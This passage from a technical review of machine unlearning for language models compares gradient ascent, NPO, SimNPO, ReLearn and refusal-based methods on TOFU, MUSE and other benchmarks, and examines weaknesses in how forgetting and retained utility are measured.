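Ren argues that the cancellation rarely lasts beyond the first token on which the two answers differ. If one continues "I think" and the other "I don't believe", every later token follows different words, so the two pushes act on different inputs. Ren adds that the pushes also accumulate differently over many tokens, because upward pushes locally raise many different plausible words, while downward pushes, wherever they are applied, send probability to the same few words that were already most likely.

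A toy experiment supports this. Ren trained a model with a 16-token vocabulary on random sequences, again with fixed features, to predict each token from the one before it. Upward pushes alone made its predictions flatter, but equal numbers of upward and downward pushes made them sharper, so the pairs did not cancel. However, random tokens lack the structure of real answers, in which the preferred and rejected texts often share most of their words. Other researchers trace displacement to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers, and Ren and Sutherland leave reconciling the two accounts to later work.

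## Forgetting fictional authors: gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

The proofs of the squeezing effect cover a penalty applied without a preferred answer alongside it. Machine unlearning applies this kind of penalty to real language models, to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. Retraining from scratch without those texts would achieve this, but it takes too much compute for a large model, so researchers look for an adjustment that takes less and gives nearly the same result. In small experiments, they can also retrain the model and check how closely the adjusted model matches the retrained one.

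Much of the demand for unlearning came from privacy law, particularly the European "right to be forgotten". Early work dealt mostly with image classifiers, but by 2022 researchers were applying gradient ascent to language models, with mixed results. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *MUSE* that one group used it to remove Enron emails from a model with little damage, while another found that unlearning toxic online comments badly hurt the model's general ability.

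### The TOFU benchmark

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, the test that most later papers use. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. Because none of these authors exist, a model can only have learned about them from this dataset. At first, GPT-4 gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and often used "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers" in their book titles, so Maini and colleagues chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance.

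The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). For comparison, the experimenter also fine-tunes a second copy, the *retrained model*, on only the authors that the first should remember. A perfect unlearning method would produce a model indistinguishable from the retrained one.

*Model utility* measures what the unlearned model still knows. It combines the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one, and a score for preferring right answers to wrong ones. Maini and colleagues compute all three on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts, then take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of the numbers is, so a model can't make up for losing general knowledge by doing well on the invented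 authors.

*Forget quality* is less intuitive. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ with the same sentence structure. For an author who writes historical fiction, for instance, a wrong answer names romance instead. The *truth ratio* is

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

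where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. A model that knows the author finds the wrong answers less likely than the right one and gets a low ratio. Maini and colleagues collect the ratios from the unlearned model and from the retrained one and compare the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the widest gap between their cumulative curves. Forget quality is the test's *p*-value, roughly the chance of seeing a gap at least that wide if both collections came from the same distribution. Before any unlearning, with 10% of the authors to forget, it was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta.

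By convention, a method succeeds if the p-value is above 0.05. Significance tests are usually run to find a difference, but here the method passes when the test doesn't find one, and a test with less data is more likely to miss a real difference. The 1% task covers two authors, which gives only 40 questions. With 40 ratios from each model, the method can pass even if the curves are 0.30 apart at their widest point. With 300 from each, the limit is about 0.11. A method could therefore pass the 1% task with a mismatch that would make it fail the 10% task.

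### Gradient ascent peaks and then collapses

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with two ways of protecting the retain set, and training on "I don't know" answers. On the 1% task, no method reached 0.05, even after ten epochs. On the larger tasks, some methods did, but by then the models were useless. Some models produced gibberish after two epochs, even when the training included retain data. One answer about a fictional author's next book started sensibly and then repeated the word "running".

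When gradient ascent with a retain term removed 5% of the fictional authors, the model's answers about the remaining fictional authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors suffered less, and its answers about general facts hardly changed. The kernel account in the previous section predicts something like this, because questions about kept and forgotten authors share a format and style, so an update on one also changes the model's answers to the other.

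Zhang and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Llama-2-7B-chat in 2024. The model is old now, and the experiment is mainly of interest because it turned researchers away from plain gradient ascent. On the 1% task, with 32 question-answer pairs in a full batch, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it peaked below 0.05 before falling to a tiny fraction of that. Meanwhile, model utility fell to zero, the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply, and the output turned to gibberish. Zhang and colleagues named this *catastrophic collapse*.

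Forget quality falls again because it measures how closely a model resembles the retrained model, which answers questions about unknown authors in fluent, plausible and wrong sentences. A model that writes gibberish is as easy to tell apart from the retrained model as the original model is, even if it has forgotten the authors. Gradient ascent brings the original model close to the retrained one before ruining it, but nothing in the loss makes it stop there.

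Stopping training at the peak is difficult because Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied from case to case, with no pattern they could discern. On the larger tasks, even perfect timing wouldn't have helped, because the peak was below the threshold. Computing forget quality also requires a retrained model, and a developer who had one would not need to unlearn.

Zhang and colleagues reported that some of the older methods passed 0.05 on the 1% task, whereas Maini and colleagues had found none that did. Zhang and colleagues used the chat version of the model, measured it after every gradient step and plotted each method at its best point, so they may have caught a peak that less frequent checks would miss.

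### Deriving NPO from DPO

Negative preference optimization keeps the downward push but makes it fade. Unlearning supplies only a rejected answer, so Zhang and colleagues deleted the preferred answer's term, $\beta\log\rho(y_w)$, from the DPO loss. Writing $r$ for the remaining ratio $\rho(y_l)$, where $y_l$ is now the text to forget, and multiplying by a constant, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)$$

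averaged over the forget set. As $r$ approaches zero the loss approaches zero too, and it can't go lower. Gradient ascent has no such floor.

Differentiating shows what this does to each training step:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the one that gradient ascent uses. For any single example NPO therefore pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, only with a different strength. At the start $r = 1$ and the weight is exactly 1. As the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, the weight falls towards 0. (If training on other examples makes the text *more* likely, the weight rises, but never above 2.)

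The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the weight begins to fade. When $\beta$ is close to zero, $r^\beta$ is close to 1 whatever $r$ is, so the weight stays near 1. The loss approaches $\log r$ plus a constant, so in the limit NPO becomes gradient ascent. The next table gives the weight for several values of $\log r$, the change in the whole text's log-probability.

| | $\log r = 0$ | $-10$ | $-50$ | $-100$ |
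|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.54 | 0.013 | 0.00009 |
| NPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.013 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Researchers usually set $\beta$ to 0.1, which means the weight falls to 0.013 when $\log r$ reaches −50. Since $\log r$ is a sum over tokens, how much each token has changed by that point depends on the length of the text. In a 50-token answer, the typical token has dropped to 37% of its former probability, while in a 500-token passage it is still at 90%. NPO therefore weakens its updates on long texts after a much smaller change in each token.

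### Linear and logarithmic divergence

NPO's fading weight slows it more and more as a text's log-probability falls. Suppose each gradient ascent step lowers the log-probability by 1, and each NPO step lowers it by an amount equal to its current weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two methods are similar at first, since a drop of 10 takes gradient ascent 10 steps and NPO about 14. A drop of 50 takes gradient ascent 50 steps and NPO about 760, and a drop of 100 takes 100 steps and about 110,000.

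Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a classifier with two labels and a single layer of weights. Training lowers the probability of the labels of $n$ forget examples for $t$ steps of size $\eta$. They measure how far the model has moved by the change in its scores on those examples. Up to constants, the distances are

$$\text{gradient ascent:}\;\; \frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO:}\;\; \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{c\,\eta\, t}{n}\Big)$$

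Gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Zhang and colleagues describe this as exponentially slower progress towards collapse. But NPO has no stopping point either, because a logarithm also grows without limit.

The theorem assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so an update on one hardly affects the rest. In a language model, the damage comes from updates that also affect other data. The theorem therefore bounds how far a model moves on the forget data, but not how much a given amount of movement harms its performance on other data.

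The harm was checked separately in a small experiment with 200 forget examples, 1,000 retain examples and a simple classifier. Both gradient ascent and NPO came very close to the retrained classifier on the forgotten data within 1,200 steps. After that, gradient ascent kept drifting away from it on the retained data, even with a loss term that trained on those data. With the same term, NPO drifted slowly and then levelled off.

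### Forgetting up to 90% of the authors

The difference was large on TOFU. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, the NPO variants achieved nearly perfect forget quality and competitive utility. At 5%, they were the only methods with forget quality above the 0.05 threshold. At 10%, none of the older methods passed the threshold, and only NPO with a retain loss combined meaningful forgetting with good utility. NPO's forget quality levelled off after several epochs, so the stopping point mattered much less.

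The same combination was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality fell to about 0.001 with the default retain-loss weight of 1. Zhang and colleagues then raised the weight to 5, and forget quality passed 0.05 with a utility above 0.55. At 90%, where only 20 authors remain, they used a weight of 12 and again exceeded both values. In all the tasks above 10%, they computed the truth ratio only on questions from the original 10% forget set, for which paraphrased and wrong answers already existed, so these results cover only a sample of the forgotten authors.

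The *retain loss* is the ordinary supervised loss on the data to be kept, added to the penalty. On the 10% task, utility rose steadily as the weight of the retain loss increased from 0 to 5. Forget quality also rose up to a weight of 2, then declined, even though one would expect the retain loss to reduce forgetting. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model gives well-formed answers with the wrong names, as the retrained model does. Their sample answers fit this explanation.

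It also fits how penalties work, because a retain set full of similar questions provides fluent answers in the right format, which NPO lacks. The most successful recipe on TOFU is therefore no longer negative-only training, since it weights the positive part of the objective 12 to 1 over the negative part.

In these experiments, the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set stayed moderate and stable for the better models but exploded under gradient ascent. Some earlier work had instead tried to maximize this divergence, on the theory that a larger divergence meant more forgetting.

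### News articles instead of invented authors

TOFU is a small, tidy dataset. Lee and colleagues tested the same methods on BBC news articles published after August 2023. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on these articles, which are newer than the model, then tried to make it forget about 0.8 million tokens of them while keeping another 1.6 million. They measured *verbatim memorization* by giving the model the opening of a forgotten article and comparing its continuation with the real one, and *knowledge* by asking questions about the articles. All three scores in the table measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100.

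| Model | Forgotten articles, verbatim | Forgotten articles, knowledge | Retained articles, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
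| NPO with KL term | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

Without a retain term, NPO destroyed the model as completely as gradient ascent did. With a retain loss, NPO kept 40.5 of the original 55.2 points, much more than gradient ascent. However, knowledge of the forgotten articles stayed at 54.6, far above the retrained model's 33.1. The model had stopped reciting the articles but could still answer questions about them, an early sign that penalizing one wording may not remove the fact. Replacing the retain loss with a KL term on the retained articles made NPO and gradient ascent perform nearly equally.

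Lee and colleagues tested each model after every epoch and stopped training the first time its retained knowledge scored below the retrained model's 55.0. The two models that scored zero therefore fell from at least 55.0 within a single epoch. Checking once per epoch can't protect against a fall that fast, and NPO's fading weight didn't slow it enough to matter. The stopping rule also complicates the result for NPO with a retain loss. Because training ended as soon as a test showed some damage, more steps might have lowered the 54.6, presumably while lowering the 40.5 further.

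The comparison favoured NPO more clearly on the Harry Potter books. With a retain loss, both methods reduced knowledge of the books to zero. On knowledge from a fan encyclopedia, which the model was supposed to retain, NPO scored 22.8 and gradient ascent scored 10.7, compared with 74.5 for a retrained model. Neither result is good enough for a developer to use. Lee and colleagues also found that retained knowledge declined as they enlarged the news forget set to 3.3 million tokens, and as they applied several removal requests in a row.

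NPO may have worked on TOFU and failed here because the news forget set is much larger than all of TOFU and contains articles instead of short answers. Implementation may also matter, since Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning* that the code for the two benchmarks formulates NPO differently. None of these papers separates the possible causes. Still, the stability that Zhang and colleagues saw on TOFU does not carry over to every dataset, and some kind of retain term looks necessary.

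### Dropping the reference model

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), including three of NPO's four inventors, traced some of NPO's weaknesses to its reference model, the original model before unlearning. NPO weights each text by how far its probability has fallen from the reference model's, not by how likely it is now. Suppose the original model memorized one answer strongly and another only weakly. The weak one may need hardly any unlearning, but NPO tries to push both far below their starting probabilities. As a result, it keeps working on text that is already nearly forgotten and gives too little weight to text the model has strongly memorized.

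They also object to the weight at the start of training. The current model is then equal to the reference model, so the weight is 1 for every example and the first steps of NPO are gradient ascent.

Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the log-ratio with the text's own log-probability divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

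The margin $\gamma$ is often 0 in practice. In that case the weight on the gradient is

$$\frac{2}{|y|}\cdot\frac{\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Take $\beta = 4.5$, one of the values that Dorna and colleagues tried. Leaving aside the division by length, an answer whose tokens average 0.9 gets a weight of 0.77, and one whose tokens average 0.5 gets 0.08. The strongly memorized answer receives about nine times the push from the very first step, whereas NPO would treat the two alike. On the 5% TOFU task Fan and colleagues report better forget quality than NPO's, with the clearest gain on strongly memorized answers.

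Removing the reference model may cause problems because the loss no longer depends on the original model. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift away from the original and lose a great deal of utility, even with a retain loss.

### Smoothed gradient ascent

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, changed the data but kept the logarithm. Ordinary label smoothing moves a little of a training target's weight onto the other options. Smoothed gradient ascent pairs each text to forget with several "normal" texts and spreads the training weight over the whole group. For TOFU, the normal texts are the most similar question-answer pairs in the retain set, or "I don't know" where nothing is similar enough. The smoothing rate sets the balance between the text to forget and the normal texts, and at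 a rate of zero the method is plain gradient ascent.

Pang and colleagues tested nine other rates on the 1% task with three models. The table lists the best forget quality among those nine.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO with retain loss | Smoothed gradient ascent, best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.405 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.097 |

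The jump in *p*-value from 0.054 to 0.405 exaggerates the improvement. With 40 questions, the gap between the two cumulative curves can change only in steps of one fortieth. A *p*-value of 0.054 corresponds to a gap of 12 fortieths, and 0.405 to a gap of 8. On Phi-1.5 the improvement is a single step, and NPO trails gradient ascent by one step on each of the three models. Choosing the best of nine rates after seeing the scores adds a further advantage.

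Gradient ascent did not make the model collapse in this test. Llama-2-7B's model utility fell from 0.624 before unlearning to 0.599 after. Unlearning two authors in a short run doesn't always change a model enough to break it, so there is reason to distrust stability comparisons that use only the smallest task.

### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B, using a similar tuning budget for each. They scored *forgetting* (higher means less remaining knowledge), *utility* relative to the original model, and *privacy*. The privacy score uses membership inference attacks, which are attempts to work out whether a text was in the training data. The score is high when these attacks perform as they would on the retrained model. Pushing a text's probability far too low hurts this score, because a conspicuously low probability can also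 reveal that the text was in the training data.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The combined scores are harmonic means, and the retrained model's 0.47 is the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores. When privacy was included, SimNPO ranked first of the eight methods, NPO was in the middle and gradient ascent with a retain loss was last. Without privacy, that version of gradient ascent ranked first, NPO fourth and SimNPO sixth.

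The ranking without privacy places six of the eight methods above the retrained model they are supposed to imitate, because it favors methods that erase more than retraining would. This is a flaw if the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, but it may be an advantage when removing instructions for a weapon. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) also found that, on TOFU, gradient ascent removes targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

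The ranking that includes privacy is also biased by how the settings were chosen. Dorna and colleagues tuned each method for forgetting and utility alone, since a real developer would have no retrained model to measure privacy against. This favours settings that forget heavily, which then score poorly on privacy, and may partly explain NPO's 0.06. The utility results are less ambiguous. SimNPO kept all of its utility, contrary to the result in *Unlearning That Lasts*, and gradient ascent with a tuned retain loss kept about four fifths, so collapse is avoidable on this task.

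In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to remove claims made in scientific papers from two newer open models, and which method did better still depended on the model. With both NPO and SimNPO, the models lost more of the knowledge they were meant to keep when there was no retain loss, as in the news experiment. The next table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for medical claims when both methods used a retain loss. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

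| Model and method | Forgotten claims | Retained claims from cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, before | 78.6 | 71.1 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 35.8 | 73.8 | 57.2 |
| NPO with retain loss | 67.4 | 74.8 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 71.9 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 55.8 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| NPO with retain loss | 26.7 | 70.2 | 47.3 |

On OLMo, gradient ascent removed far more than NPO, with little harm to general performance. On Llama, NPO removed more but lowered the exam score by 17 points. Paul and colleagues conclude that methods with a retain loss largely preserve general performance, which is true of most of their runs. In the Llama NPO run, however, the score on the retained claims rose by seven points while the exam score fell, and scores on two other general tests barely changed. The retain loss protected performance on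 the kind of question it included. A developer who checked only the retain set would have concluded that the model had improved.

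## Where the probability of forgotten text goes

In the news experiment, NPO with a retain loss removed the articles' wording but left most of the knowledge. Researchers have to read what the model writes in place of that wording to find out where the probability went.

### Paraphrases that survive

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B to forget 10% of TOFU's invented authors. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "always", even when asked which city the Acropolis is in. After NPO, it wrote fluently, and some of its answers were still correct. For example, the original model had learned that one author writes in English to reach a global audience, and the NPO model answered, "She mainly writes in English."

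The usual scores did not detect this. The probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20. Li and colleagues call such cases *spurious unlearning*. In another case, the model still gave a book's exact title, "The Village That Vanished", although the original answer's probability score was 0.17.

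To see whether these cases were typical, the researchers collected many different answers from the original model and split them by probability into a top 20%, a middle 40% and a bottom 40%. A second language model rated how close each answer was in meaning to the one to be forgotten. The most probable group was the closest. The NPO model's answers were slightly less close than that group but closer than the middle one, and much closer than a retrained model's answers.

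Early in training, both gradient ascent and NPO made the top band more likely and the target less likely. Gradient ascent later made the top band less likely too, as the model collapsed, but under NPO the top band stayed likely. The fading penalty that protects the model from collapse therefore also seems to keep the paraphrases likely.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the squeezing effect, although that term strictly applies to penalties on *unlikely* outputs, and the penalized answer here starts as the most likely one. The early phase is more like penalizing A in the four-answer example, where the second most likely answer gained most. For a memorized fact, the next most likely answers are often paraphrases. The kernel should lower their probability along with the target's, as in Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, but here they evidently gained more from redistribution than they lost, at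 least at first.

### Penalizing the paraphrases too

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called *bootstrapping*, which uses the model's own most confident predictions as extra negative examples. A token version splits the penalty at each position, with a share $1-\lambda$ falling on the token to forget and a share $\lambda$ divided among the model's most probable tokens (ten, in the best setting) in proportion to their probabilities. A sequence version samples several complete answers to each question and adds them to the forget set. In their experiments, both versions steadily lowered the probability of the target text along with that of the model's most probable outputs.

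The token version changes the gradient less than one might expect. If the ten tokens hold a total probability $P$, one step moves the logit of an alternative $j$ among them by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\, p(j)\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{P}\right)$$

compared with $\eta\, p(j)$ under gradient ascent. The best setting was $\lambda = 0.2$, so the logit falls only if the ten tokens together hold less than 20% of the probability. When they hold nearly all of it, the step is simply a gradient ascent step at four fifths of the size. (The method also allows the trainer to flatten the model's predictions first, which alters these proportions.) The sequence version does penalize other wordings outright, and it scored higher than the token version in all nine comparisons, which covered three model sizes and three sizes of forget set.

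The sequence version's combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than NPO's. On the largest model and forget set, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for a retrained model. These scores are automatic, and several closely resemble the ones that had failed to detect the paraphrases. Li and colleagues also report ratings by a language model, but these are hard to interpret because, in the published instructions, the top similarity rating means both success and identical meaning.

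The method's sampling also slows training, and memory use grows with the number of sampled answers, so more than five per question did not fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor. The shares need tuning for each model and dataset. Blocking the paraphrases moved probability to false or incoherent answers. Asked which language the same author writes in, the token-version model gave the fluent but false answer "the Taiwanese dialect", while the sequence-version model's reply broke down into phrases like "translation agony".

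### The probability seesaw

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift among single tokens and calls it a *probability seesaw*, because lowering one token's probability raises the probability of others. The paper compares the five most probable next tokens before and after unlearning in two models.

The Llama-2 model had several plausible next tokens. Suppression first lowered the probability of the leading token, and the second most likely token, which could also begin a sensitive answer, took its place. As suppression continued, the other leading tokens also became less likely, and the probability moved to unrelated tokens. The Gemma-2 model had one dominant token and no strong runner-up, so suppressing that token immediately spread probability over random tokens.

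The effect of removing the most likely token depends on the starting distribution. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.60 and the second most likely has 0.25. If the first drops to zero and the others keep their proportions, the second rises to about 0.63. Now suppose the most likely token has 0.97 and thirty others have 0.001 each. Removing it gives each of the thirty about 0.03, so the next token is close to a random draw from them.

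So a model with two likely ways to begin an answer is more likely to leak the forgotten content than a model with only one, which is more likely to produce gibberish. But Xu and colleagues did not test this by varying the number of likely openings within one model. Their two models also differ in family and size, and the evidence is a set of inspected examples.

### Training on a replacement answer

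ReLearn avoids the seesaw by training the model on replacement answers, so that probability moves to them from the forgotten text. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrites each question about the forgotten material in several ways, changing the wording, the context or the logic, or adding noise. It then writes a relevant but vague answer, for example that someone can be reached through "conventional electronic communication channels". A further check sends back any answer that introduces new private details.

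The trainer fine-tunes the model on these answers, mixed with general questions and the retain set, and adds a KL term on the retain set to the loss. No part of the loss directly lowers the original answer's probability.

Xu and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU and on KnowUnDo, a dataset of invented private information. They counted an answer as forgotten if it contained few of the original's key names and details, or contradicted it. GPT-4o rated fluency and relevance from 1 to 5, and the table shows both ratings for questions about forgotten material.

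| Data and method | Forgotten | Fluency | Relevance | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowUnDo, before | 0.02 | 4.90 | 4.74 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 4.94 | 4.10 | 0.74 |
| TOFU, before | 0.03 | 4.88 | 4.32 | 0.94 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
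| NPO with retain loss | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.54 |
| ReLearn | 0.81 | 4.76 | 3.55 | 0.98 |

Gradient ascent and NPO get nearly perfect forgetting scores because their models produce gibberish, which contains no names or details. ReLearn's answers are readable, so whether they pass depends on their content. Between 12% and 19% of them fail, which is a high rate for private data.

The gains in retained knowledge are large, but the comparison favours ReLearn because it used a retain loss, a KL term and general questions to protect the model, while each version of the other methods had only one protective loss. A model can also stay fluent without replacement answers. NPO with a KL term instead of a retain loss scored 4.65 for fluency on KnowUnDo, though it retained only 0.35 of the other knowledge. ReLearn also needs a capable model to write its training data. For KnowUnDo, this used about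 1.15 million input tokens and 0.31 million output tokens, and the whole process took around four hours, including training.

### When the replacement is "I don't know"

Training a model to give a fixed refusal takes much less work, because the same reply serves every question. But the model can also start refusing questions it should answer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, trace this to a mismatch between the refusal training and the usual method of protecting the model's other answers.

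On TOFU, unlearning questions about some authors also affects the model's answers about authors it should retain. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of correct answers to both kinds of question, and a retain loss is designed to counteract that drop on the retained ones. Training on "I don't know" barely lowers those probabilities but makes refusal more likely on both kinds of question, and a retain loss that only supports the correct answer does little to stop this. In one test of this method, word overlap with the correct answers fell almost as fast on retained questions as on forgotten ones, because the model refused most of both.

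The model can refuse a question while the correct answer keeps its probability because of how Yuan and colleagues score the answer. Their score averages over the answer's tokens, with the model predicting each one from the correct tokens before it. The model now begins its own response with "I", the start of a refusal, but it can still complete the correct answer well once someone has started it.

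Their fix, *answer preservation*, adds a loss on each retained question $x$, with correct answer $y$ and refusal $y'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\log p(y\mid x) - \beta\log p(y'\mid x)\big)$$

This is the DPO loss without a reference model, and the refusal is now the negative example.

Yuan and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 20 real people. They measured utility on 20 other people who were not in the training data. TriviaQA consists of short factual questions, and GSM8K consists of math word problems.

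| Method | Utility on other people | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know" with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| DPO towards refusals, with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| "I don't know" with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy with retain loss | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

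The refusals spread to questions that resemble the training questions. They ruined answers about other people and did serious damage on TriviaQA, but hardly affected the word problems. (Utility is again a harmonic mean, so one very low component can produce the 0.00.) Answer preservation reversed most of the loss on questions about other people and part of the loss on TriviaQA.

Maximum entropy, in the last row, instead trains the model towards giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability when it reads forgotten material. It has the best balance in this test, but a model that learned this perfectly would answer questions about that material with random tokens.

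Training toward a refusal can also have local effects if the loss gives small gradients while refusals are still unlikely. *Unlearning That Lasts* trains the model to reply "No idea", using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded and symmetric relative of the KL divergence. If $q$ is the current probability of a refusal token, the absolute gradients on the logits sum to $2(1-q)$ for the ordinary supervised loss and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for the Jensen–Shannon loss. At $q = 0.01$ these are 1.98 and 0.05. The supervised loss therefore has its largest gradients at the start of training, when the model has not yet changed and the term that holds it to its original behaviour has nothing to correct.

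With the gentler loss, 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related but retained questions were refusals or degenerate text. Accuracy on retained questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, and to 51.3% with a KL version of the method.

### Measuring more than exact recall

Word overlap is a poor guide to what a model knows, because a correct answer can score lower than a guess. Yuan and colleagues found that a model retrained without the text to be forgotten still had an average ROUGE-L of 0.41 with the correct answers, since replies to the same question share much of their phrasing. GPT-4o judged 74% of that model's answers to be fabrications. A correct answer from a different model, "She mainly writes in English", scored only 0.20.

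A better test asks for the same fact in many ways. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 facts about each of several real events with three kinds of question. Direct questions name the event and ask for the fact, reverse questions give the fact and ask for the event, and indirect questions identify the event only through clues. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant elicits it.

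After NPO training on an older set of questions about the Challenger disaster, Llama-3.2-3B still retained 16% of the facts when tested with direct questions alone and 96% when tested with all three kinds. Adding reverse questions and more varied retained material to the training reduced the 96% to 12%, so much of the leakage came from narrow training data and not from the NPO loss alone. Paul and colleagues saw a similar gap with scientific claims. Their models made far fewer errors when the test questions were worded differently from those used in unlearning.

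Scoring a model by the worst of many replies is strict, but it also raises the score of a model that has unlearned nothing. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, it raised the original model's score by 31 percentage points and the scores of unlearned models by up to 43. Results scored this way should therefore include the original model's score for comparison.

Questions that test retained knowledge need similar variety. Peleg and colleagues asked for the first repeated letter in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but the NPO model answered C, even though the question has nothing to do with the disaster.

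Evaluators also have to check that the answers are readable. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so repetitive text can get a better (lower) score than normal sentences. In Xu and colleagues' KnowUnDo test, gradient ascent's repetitive output had a perplexity of 1.33, compared with 8.60 for the original model's normal sentences. Fluent answers can also be risky. Peleg and colleagues found that an NPO model answered a question about a real singer with an invented scandal.

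Multiple-choice exams miss most of this because the model doesn't have to write anything. The software picks the option letter with the highest probability. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, SimNPO and the "No idea" method both scored 57.7% on MMLU. But when a judge compared their replies to ordinary requests with the original model's, SimNPO's win rate was 0.10 and the "No idea" method's was 0.48, where 0.50 means equal quality.

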